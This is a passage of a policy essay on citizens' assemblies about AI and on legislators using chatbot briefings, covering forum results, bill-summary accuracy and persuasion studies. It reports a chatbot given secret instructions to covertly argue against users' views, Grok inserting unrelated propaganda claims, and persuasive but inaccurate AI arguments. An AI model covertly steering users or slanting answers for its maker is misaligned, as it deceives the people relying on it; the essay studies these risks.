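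The forum had a control group of 1,108 people who only answered the two questionnaires. This is a better design than Belgium's, but the comparison isn't a clean experiment. Organisers invited 3,974 volunteers to the discussions and 39% came, while 74% of the control group returned the second questionnaire. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may change their minds more readily than people willing only to fill in a questionnaire. The German groups also differed slightly on 13 of 36 proposals before the discussions.

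Views of AI improved in all four countries, and again in the five countries of a 2024 forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the same for a November 2025 forum of 319 Americans, where the share who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose from 38% to 47%. Among Americans at the 2023 forum, the share had been 54% at the end. The 2025 participants were a new sample and started 16 points below that, so whatever the earlier group learned had not spread to the public.

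The 2025 forum discussed AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees. Support for having no rules on their use in public fell from 36% to 24%, and support for letting the wearer decide when the glasses record rose from 73% to 86%. "Don't know" answers nearly disappeared.

That month Meta also joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in a forum of 503 people in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance unless users had safeguards, such as approving each action before it became final. Academics and nonprofit groups checked the briefing materials.

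There is little evidence that these forums changed any decisions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists what participants thought and calls the forum a possible blueprint, but it doesn't report any change to a product or policy. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of areas the company was already focusing on.

Meta also picked the countries for the 2023 forum. When the 2025 forum asked who should make the rules for AI glasses, every possible answer was about how people may use them, not what companies may sell. The briefings may have been fair, but a legislator can't decide whether to regulate Meta based on a discussion of how its customers should behave.

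### Switzerland, Ireland and proposals for a global assembly

In November 2025, 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland met for four days in Lausanne. The organiser was a research centre at the technical university EPFL, which shared the cost with a foundation. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists their 20 proposals, which include a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. Members left with a more favourable view of AI and rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11.

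Still, one of the centre's professors gave the opening lecture on AI, and one proposal is for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as its first example. Members may well have thought of that unprompted, but the centre could have avoided the question of whether the lecture influenced them by letting another institution give it.

In Ireland, a jury of 24 people met between September and December 2024 to discuss AI in health care and asked for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has since called twice for a full citizens' assembly on AI, most recently in June 2026.

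In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to decide how fast frontier AI should advance. Connected by Data's campaign, *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, aims to build citizen deliberation into international talks. Unlike in Ireland, no government would have to respond to a global assembly.

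Members finished with a better opinion of AI in the Belgian and Swiss panels and in all ten national samples that Stanford reports. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises an experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues in which people who learned about particular uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of them than a control group did. Knowledge may reduce vague fears, but it is also possible that demonstrations mostly show AI working, or that the organisers like AI. An assembly is therefore unlikely to give campaigners for strict rules an alarmed verdict on AI, but companies can't assume it will oppose regulation. The Americans who discussed AI glasses, for example, became both more favourable to AI and keener on rules.

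### Does anyone outside the room follow an assembly?

The best evidence comes from subjects other than AI. British Columbia's government promised to put its assembly's proposal to a referendum. The members recommended a new voting system by 146 votes to 7, and in May 2005 the proposal won 57.7% of the vote, just short of the 60% it needed. Few voters understood the system well. Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues surveyed voters during the campaign and found that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote yes, even if they knew little about the proposal itself. They were using the assembly as a cue, which was sensible because its members had studied the question and had no careers at stake.

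The cue worked only on voters who had heard of the assembly. When British Columbia voted again in 2009, long after the assembly had left the news, support fell to 39%. Few voters noticed a similar assembly in Ontario, and its proposal got 37% in 2007. The votes also differed in other ways, such as how hard opponents campaigned, so publicity may not explain the whole gap.

Irish politicians have used assemblies to handle subjects they were afraid of. An assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion, and 64% voted to allow it for any reason. A parliamentary committee then considered the assembly's report, and in 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban by 66% to 34%. But an assembly's involvement evidently doesn't guarantee voters' approval. In 2024 they heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that had grown out of another assembly, after the government changed the assembly's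 wording.

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review brings together about two dozen voters for four or five days to study one ballot measure, and the state prints their one-page statement in the pamphlet it sends to every voter's household. In an experiment by John Gastil and colleagues, voters randomly chosen to see the statement answered more factual questions about the measure correctly than voters who were not shown it. This was true even of people whose party or outlook might have made them resist the information.

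Many voters never read the panel's statement, though. In 2010 the panel opposed a measure on mandatory prison sentences by 21 to 3, but it passed with 57% of the vote. In Gastil's experiment, people who read the statement were much less likely to support the measure. American voters decided 41 ballot measures on data centres in 2026, and an Oregon-style statement would suit such votes well.

From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which did technology assessment for parliament, ran consensus conferences aimed at legislators. In each, about 15 lay people prepared over two weekends, questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a report. After the first conference, on gene technology, parliament kept the genetic engineering of animals out of a research funding programme. The board's closeness to parliament probably mattered as much as its method. The government stopped funding the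 board about 25 years after the first conference.

### Objections

Petit and Oleart accuse the organisers of the Belgian panel of "citizenwashing", or using ordinary people to make existing policy look popular. They report that most of the 40 or so experts came from universities, consultancies and business, while digital rights groups and trade unions were missing. A Microsoft employee also sat on the panel's oversight committee, according to the official account. When early sessions turned critical of AI, the organisers changed the experts for the last session to restore what they saw as balance. At an earlier EU panel on virtual worlds, members watched a promotional film by the carmaker Renault with no critical reply, and in the final working session one of them asked for a definition of the metaverse.

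The choice of experts is a serious fault, but the Belgian panel did not simply endorse the industry's views. It suggested a tax on robots to pay for retraining and called monopolies in AI unsustainable. Organisers can deal with most of the problem by giving known critics an equal say over the briefing and the speakers, and by publishing both. A sponsor with more money could run two panels on the same question with different organisers. If the panels reach similar answers, the framing probably didn't decide the result.

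People who volunteer also differ from people who don't. In Switzerland, organisers sent 7,000 letters and found 177 people willing to take part for four days. Of these volunteers, 49% had a university-level degree, compared with 44% of everyone who answered the survey. Only 7% placed themselves on the right, compared with 11% of everyone who answered. The final draw more than corrected for education but only partly for politics. Quotas can't correct for traits the organisers didn't ask about, such as how much someone enjoys debating with strangers.

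Letting people choose themselves is much worse, as Britain found in 2003 with GM Nation, a government-funded debate on genetically modified crops. Anyone could attend one of several hundred meetings or fill in a questionnaire, and about 37,000 people sent one in. More than eight in ten of them said they would not be happy to eat genetically modified food. A representative survey that summer found about 36% opposed to such food, 13% in favour and most of the rest undecided. The questions differed, but not by enough to explain the gap. The organisers also ran small groups for people who had not come forward, and their members became more worried as they learned more, so deliberation doesn't always make people like a technology.

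Governments can ignore an assembly's recommendations, and often do. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without a filter". Its members later gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their proposals. A convener can prevent some of this by committing to a reply before the assembly meets, as British Columbia did. Legislators who won't commit to anything should not spend money on an assembly, because members who have given up several weekends will complain publicly if their work is ignored.

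The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart cite, objects even to assemblies whose decisions governments follow. She argues that giving power to a few citizens means asking everyone else to defer to them blindly, and that this isn't self-government. But rationally ignorant voters already defer to parties, newspapers and celebrities, and a hundred people who have heard both sides are a better guide than most of those. Her objection is much stronger against an assembly that makes law than against one that advises a legislature or precedes a referendum, where voters can still reject the proposal.

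The last worry is that lay people can't handle technical questions. British Columbia's members learned a good deal about voting systems, but they had most of a year. After the 2023 forum, which lasted a weekend, 37% of the American participants could say how a chatbot works. An assembly on AI should probably teach less about neural networks and more about what a proposed law would require companies to do, and test whether members understand that before they vote.

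### Which AI questions to ask

An assembly works best on questions where people can understand the options in a day or two but still disagree because they want different things.

| Question | Suitable? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should the state be able to delay a model until outside testers have finished? | Yes | It sets safety against delay |
| Who should set danger thresholds: the company, a panel or the state? | Yes | It depends on whom people trust |
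| Should children be able to use companion chatbots? | Yes | Members know the subject from daily life |
| How fast should frontier AI advance? | Partly | Experts dispute the risks, and one country can't enforce the answer alone |
| Is 10^26 operations the right compute threshold? | No | It is a technical proxy that needs regular revision |
| Can a test reveal an ability that a model is hiding? | No | The answer is a fact, whatever people prefer |
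| Should members accept an amendment filed last night? | No | An assembly takes months |

Slowness is less of a problem for questions about values. Belgium's process took four and a half months from the first letters to the final report, long enough for a new model to make some of the evidence out of date. But a judgment about how much delay is worth accepting for a given amount of safety should last longer than a description of any one model.

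For the question about delay, a legislature could give 100 people four choices: no power to delay a release, a fixed wait of 30 days, a wait until the testers finish, or a ban on release if the model fails the tests. Members would need to know who does the testing, how long it takes, how a delay would harm companies and users, and what the tests can miss. A safety researcher and a company scientist could write the briefing together and mark the sentences they disagree on. The members would then vote privately, and the committee in charge of the bill would have to respond to the result in writing before finishing it.

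## Briefings written by AI

Anyone willing to ask a chatbot can now learn what is in an AI bill within minutes, whereas a citizens' assembly needs months to answer a question about AI policy. Downs's theory predicts that AI will mostly help people who already wanted to know, because the knowledge itself is no more useful to people than before.

### What cheaper learning changes

In the earlier calculation, a voter spent ten hours reading, with each hour valued at $30. If a chatbot can teach the same amount in ten minutes, the cost falls from $300 to $5, which is still about 3 million times what a selfish voter gains.

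The result is different for voters who care a little about other people.

| Value the voter puts on a stranger's dollar | Return on studying | Worth ten hours ($300)? | Worth ten minutes ($5)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Almost nothing | No | No |
| 1 cent | $5.50 | No | Just |
| 10 cents | $55 | No | Yes |
| 55 cents | $302.50 | Just | Yes |

The break-even point falls from about 55 cents to just under one cent, which may be roughly where most people are. But ten minutes with a chatbot probably teaches less than ten hours of reading. If it improves the voter's choice by 3 percentage points instead of 10, the break-even point is 3 cents.

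The time saved by AI briefings helps legislators more than voters, because lack of time is a bigger part of legislators' problem. A state legislator who gave two hours to each of 28 AI bills would need 56 hours, but she could read a ten-minute briefing on each in less than five. Understanding the bills would still win her few votes.

Unlike a lobbyist's free help, a chatbot's can also be used on any subject an office chooses. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (August 2026) reports that Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, uses AI for policy research, speeches, constituents' email and writing legislation. Senators there have no full-time staff, and without AI she would presumably depend more on lobbyists.

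Briefings written by AI don't help people who are inadvertently ignorant, since someone who has never heard of danger thresholds won't ask a chatbot who sets them.

### How many voters ask

People with a free chatbot seldom ask it about politics, which suggests that cost is not the main obstacle. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, of 250,000 American conversations from the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterms. About 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

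These are shares of conversations, and someone who uses a chatbot daily at work may still ask it one question about a ballot measure. In the AP-NORC poll from the same week that Labow reports, 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Most political use is practical. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and handling documents made up 89.5% of users' messages in the political conversations it analysed.

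*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports randomised trials that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran with 2,858 British participants. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, participants judged true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then judged the claims again. Their knowledge improved by almost the same amount with either tool.

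Chatbots didn't spread misinformation in these trials, but they taught people no more than search engines did. Search engines have been free for decades, and Somin found that Americans' political knowledge stayed roughly flat over that time. The researchers also told participants to look something up, and voters at home get no such instruction.

Two smaller studies suggest that how much people learn from a chatbot depends heavily on the person. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) tested people in the United States and India before and after they discussed issues such as crime and unemployment with a chatbot. It concludes that people's engagement and sense of efficacy matter more than the chatbot's explanations. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that gives voting advice, people with fairly high political interest had twice the odds of reporting a larger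 gain in knowledge as those with the highest interest. Participants rated their own gains, but the pattern makes sense if the most interested people already knew most of the material and the least interested asked few questions.

### What Congress does with chatbots

In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group, 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That put AI level with experts and web searches, according to *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026). Among Republicans, 69% used AI daily, compared with 57% of Democrats. The survey covered the White House and federal agencies as well as Congress, so it doesn't give a figure for Congress alone.

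In *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026), Aubrey Wilson of the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation says House staff are allowed to use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and Senate staff can use all of these except Claude. Wilson, who trains congressional offices, says some staff have never written a prompt. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and about half are in use.

In June 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office submitted a summary of an amendment that included the words "Claude responded". This broke no rule. House guidance forbids staff to give a chatbot constituents' personal details, make deepfakes, or let AI make personnel decisions or decide the final text of a bill. Most staff who spoke to The Washington Post didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of the House or Senate disciplining anyone for breaking them. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan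 Democrat, wrote her own rules, which let her staff use AI to speed up work but not to produce final speeches, and her office makes unannounced checks.

Chatbots can also affect what members hear from people. One House subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write members' questions. At a hearing on AI regulation, the choice of witnesses largely determines what members learn.

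It's hard to tell how much AI briefings change legislation. For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, the blogger Nicholas Decker ran recent bills and the Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings, through software that detects AI writing. He reports that AI wrote about a quarter of the documents recently submitted to the Record, mostly ceremonial remarks, and that he found no change in the policies that bills proposed. But the software can only detect AI wording, so it would miss a memo that an aide based on an AI briefing but wrote in his own words.

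### How accurate the answers are

The worst result comes from the Congressional Research Service, which has a backlog of bills to summarise. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that the service had tested six models over two years on about 1,000 bills. Fewer than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Legis1, a congressional news service, reports 3,000 summaries, which would fit the figure of 1,000 bills if several models summarised the same ones.

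The figure is weak evidence about the best current models. Neither account names the six, but two years of testing goes back to about mid-2024. Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024) reported that the service was already developing five models in March of that year. Some of the six were therefore probably several generations old when Donfried testified.

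Judging whole summaries also makes the models look worse than judging single statements would. Suppose a summary contains 20 statements and fails if any is wrong. If each statement has an 84% chance of being right, and errors are independent, 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, of the summaries pass. At 97% a little over half pass, and at 99.5% about 90% do. The service also judged style and balance, so 84% isn't an estimate of the models' accuracy. A summary that fails can still be mostly right, which makes its errors harder to notice.

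Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that she wasn't confident in AI models' accuracy. The service has now split the work into steps and hopes AI can start by identifying which bills are about to reach the floor. The service plans to spend a year comparing five commercial tools, and their makers will probably have replaced the tested versions before the comparison ends.

AI-drafted bills have also caused trouble for the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) repeats the view of someone who has advised the office, quoted in Politico, that it spends more time fixing these bills than it would need to write them from scratch. *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) reports that Wade Ballou, who used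 to run the office, said AI will miss details such as whether some money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. These are complaints from experienced people, and nobody has published an error rate.

### How much a chatbot can sway its user

An accurate briefing can still push the reader towards one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers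 at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

The AI's advantage came from the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, with nearly 77,000 participants (University of Oxford, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, 2025), the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate (LSE, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, 2025).

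Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters less for a legislator who votes two days after reading a briefing.

Velez and colleagues tested whether a company could change its users' minds without their noticing. First, 3,160 registered voters spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the ordinary version's users had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

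Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, though a broader measure of attitudes showed a small real effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. The covert version rarely had a chance to argue. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the argument, even after the researchers added features that encouraged economic questions. Its users also rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

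Voters' lack of interest therefore gives them some protection, because they rarely start the conversations in which a chatbot would be persuasive. A legislative aide who asks a chatbot for a briefing on an AI bill has started one, so the aide's situation is closer to the open conversation. However, the chatbot may have no instructions to take a side, and the aide works for someone who may already have a position. Neither experiment tested legislators or their staff.

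### When the briefer's maker has a stake

A chatbot that briefs Congress on AI regulation is made by a company that Congress might regulate. Microsoft, for example, makes Copilot and wanted the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws.

This doesn't show that Copilot slants its answers, and none of these experiments tested whether chatbots favour their makers on AI policy. But a company could easily make its chatbot do so. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed because the insertions were so crude. They would find it much harder to spot bias in a summary that always gave the cost of a rule before its purpose. A model might also become biased by accident if it learned mostly from text that treats AI as a business story.

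A user who replaces a trusted adviser with a chatbot has to judge whether the chatbot is trustworthy as well as whether it is right. Lupia and McCubbins's conditions for relying on an adviser include knowledge and shared interests. A chatbot can draw on far more information about an AI bill than most unions or churches can, but its user can't tell whether its maker wants the same outcome. Some safeguards remain, because someone may check the chatbot's claims, and the company may lose customers if people catch it misleading them.

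Competition between the companies also helps. OpenAI's president and Anthropic fund opposing political networks, so an aide who asks both companies' chatbots about the same clause gets something like competing endorsers. But this doesn't work where all the companies want the same thing, as they might when it comes to avoiding legal liability for harm their models cause.

Congress could run its own system. The Library of Congress asked for $5.4 million in 2026 to build a platform to manage AI models for the Congressional Research Service, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem* raises the question of whether the legislature should own such tools or leave them to the AI companies. Owning the platform would let the Library control the instructions, the source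 documents and the records of what staff asked. If it ran a company's model, though, that company would still have controlled how the model was trained.

### Drafting common ground

AI can also help people agree on a text, which may suit a committee better than being persuaded. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about fair public argument. It works like this:

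1. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts and chooses the one with the broadest support.
4. Members criticise that draft, and the system revises it.
5. Members vote on the result.

In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. The groups were also less divided afterward. The preference was small, but the AI can mediate for thousands of groups at once.

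Staff from both parties could each write what they want from an AI bill's clause on outside testing, then ask the AI system for a shared statement before anyone drafts legal text. That could shorten the first meeting. It wouldn't tell them whether outside testing works, because the system builds statements from what members already think. Elected members, unlike the volunteers in the experiments, also have donors, leaders and voters to satisfy.

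### How to check an AI briefing

A legislative office can do most of this with one aide and two chatbots.

1. Write down the decision, and the facts it turns on, before opening a chatbot. The aide will otherwise tend to accept whatever the first answer treats as important.
2. Give the chatbot the official text of the bill, not just its name. Use only public documents unless the office has approved the tool for confidential ones.
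3. Ask who must do what, by when, what happens if they don't, and who decides the technical questions. Require a page number and the exact words for every claim, and limit the answer to one page. Hackenburg's results suggest that a flood of claims persuades people whether or not the claims are true.
4. Put the same request to a model from another company, ideally one on the other side of the issue, without showing it the first answer.
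5. Ask both for the strongest case against the bill, or for it if the member is opposed, and for the policy choices that the text leaves open.
6. Have a person compare every claim with the source. Someone outside the companies should check claims about what models can do or what tests can show.
7. Record the tool, the date, the prompt and each correction, and state on the page that AI helped to write it.

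The question about open choices follows an old practice. TaxProf Blog describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main drafter of tax law for much of the postwar period, asked committee staff what they wanted and what each choice would lead to before he wrote any legal language. An aide can get the same kind of questions from a chatbot at any hour. This is safer than asking it for the finished clause, because the aide has to supply the answers.

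Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they learned from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes. Their disagreements are more useful for deciding what to check. Checking the models' claims won't reveal what both left out, but an aide can test for omissions by picking a provision she knows is in the bill and seeing whether the summaries mention it.

The log lets the office estimate its own error rate. If staff check 200 claims and find no errors, the true rate is probably below 1.5% (the 95% upper limit is about three divided by the number of claims checked, provided that the claims are independent). If they find 20 errors, about one claim in ten is wrong, and a page with ten claims has roughly a 65% chance of containing at least one error. The office should start a new count whenever the company changes the model.

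An aide who has to check every line of a long AI-written summary may save no time. Chatbots are therefore most useful for finding the few pages that matter in a very long bill, so that a person can read them.

### One clause in a 1,000-page bill

Before Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the 2025 budget bill, a chatbot could have given her a one-page summary. The summary might well have left out the bill's 450 words on AI, since most of the bill was about taxes, spending and the border. She would have found the section by asking "What does this bill do about AI?", but she had no reason to ask that.

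She had strong views about the powers of the states. Her office could have kept a list of five or ten things she would never knowingly vote for and checked every bill against it. One item would read: "List every provision that would stop a state from enforcing its own laws, with page numbers and exact words." That request doesn't mention AI, but a good answer would have included pages 278 and 279. The list deals with inadvertent ignorance because someone has to write down only once what the member cares about, and the search then takes a few minutes per bill.

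An aide would next read the section on page 278. Under it, no state "may enforce" the laws in question for ten years. Clay Higgins missed that this wording made the ban mandatory.

The exceptions are harder to judge. The House text spared laws that made AI easier to use and some general laws that treated AI like other technology. Whether a particular Georgia law on children's privacy would have survived is a legal question, and two chatbots could both be confidently wrong about it. The aide could use chatbots to list the Georgia laws at risk, then call the state attorney general's office about the ones Greene cared about most.

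The AI companies' interests also matter for this clause. Microsoft wanted the ban, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it that June. Suppose, as an invented example, that Microsoft's Copilot described the section as "a temporary pause while Congress writes a national standard" and Anthropic's Claude described it as "a ten-year ban on state AI safety laws". Each description would leave something out, because the section contained no national standard and reached well beyond safety laws. An aide who noticed the difference would know to check both points in the text.

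The note to Greene could then be four lines long:

- Page 278 would stop Georgia from enforcing most laws that regulate AI until 2035.
- Laws that make AI easier to use, and some general laws, are exempt.
- Supporters say that 50 sets of rules would slow innovation. Opponents say that Congress has no rules of its own to replace them.
- An aide checked the text. The attorney general's office has not yet confirmed which Georgia laws are affected.

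This might take an aide an hour, and Greene might need one minute to read the list. It would have been just as useful the night before the vote, when leaders were still changing the text, because an aide could have redone it for the final version.
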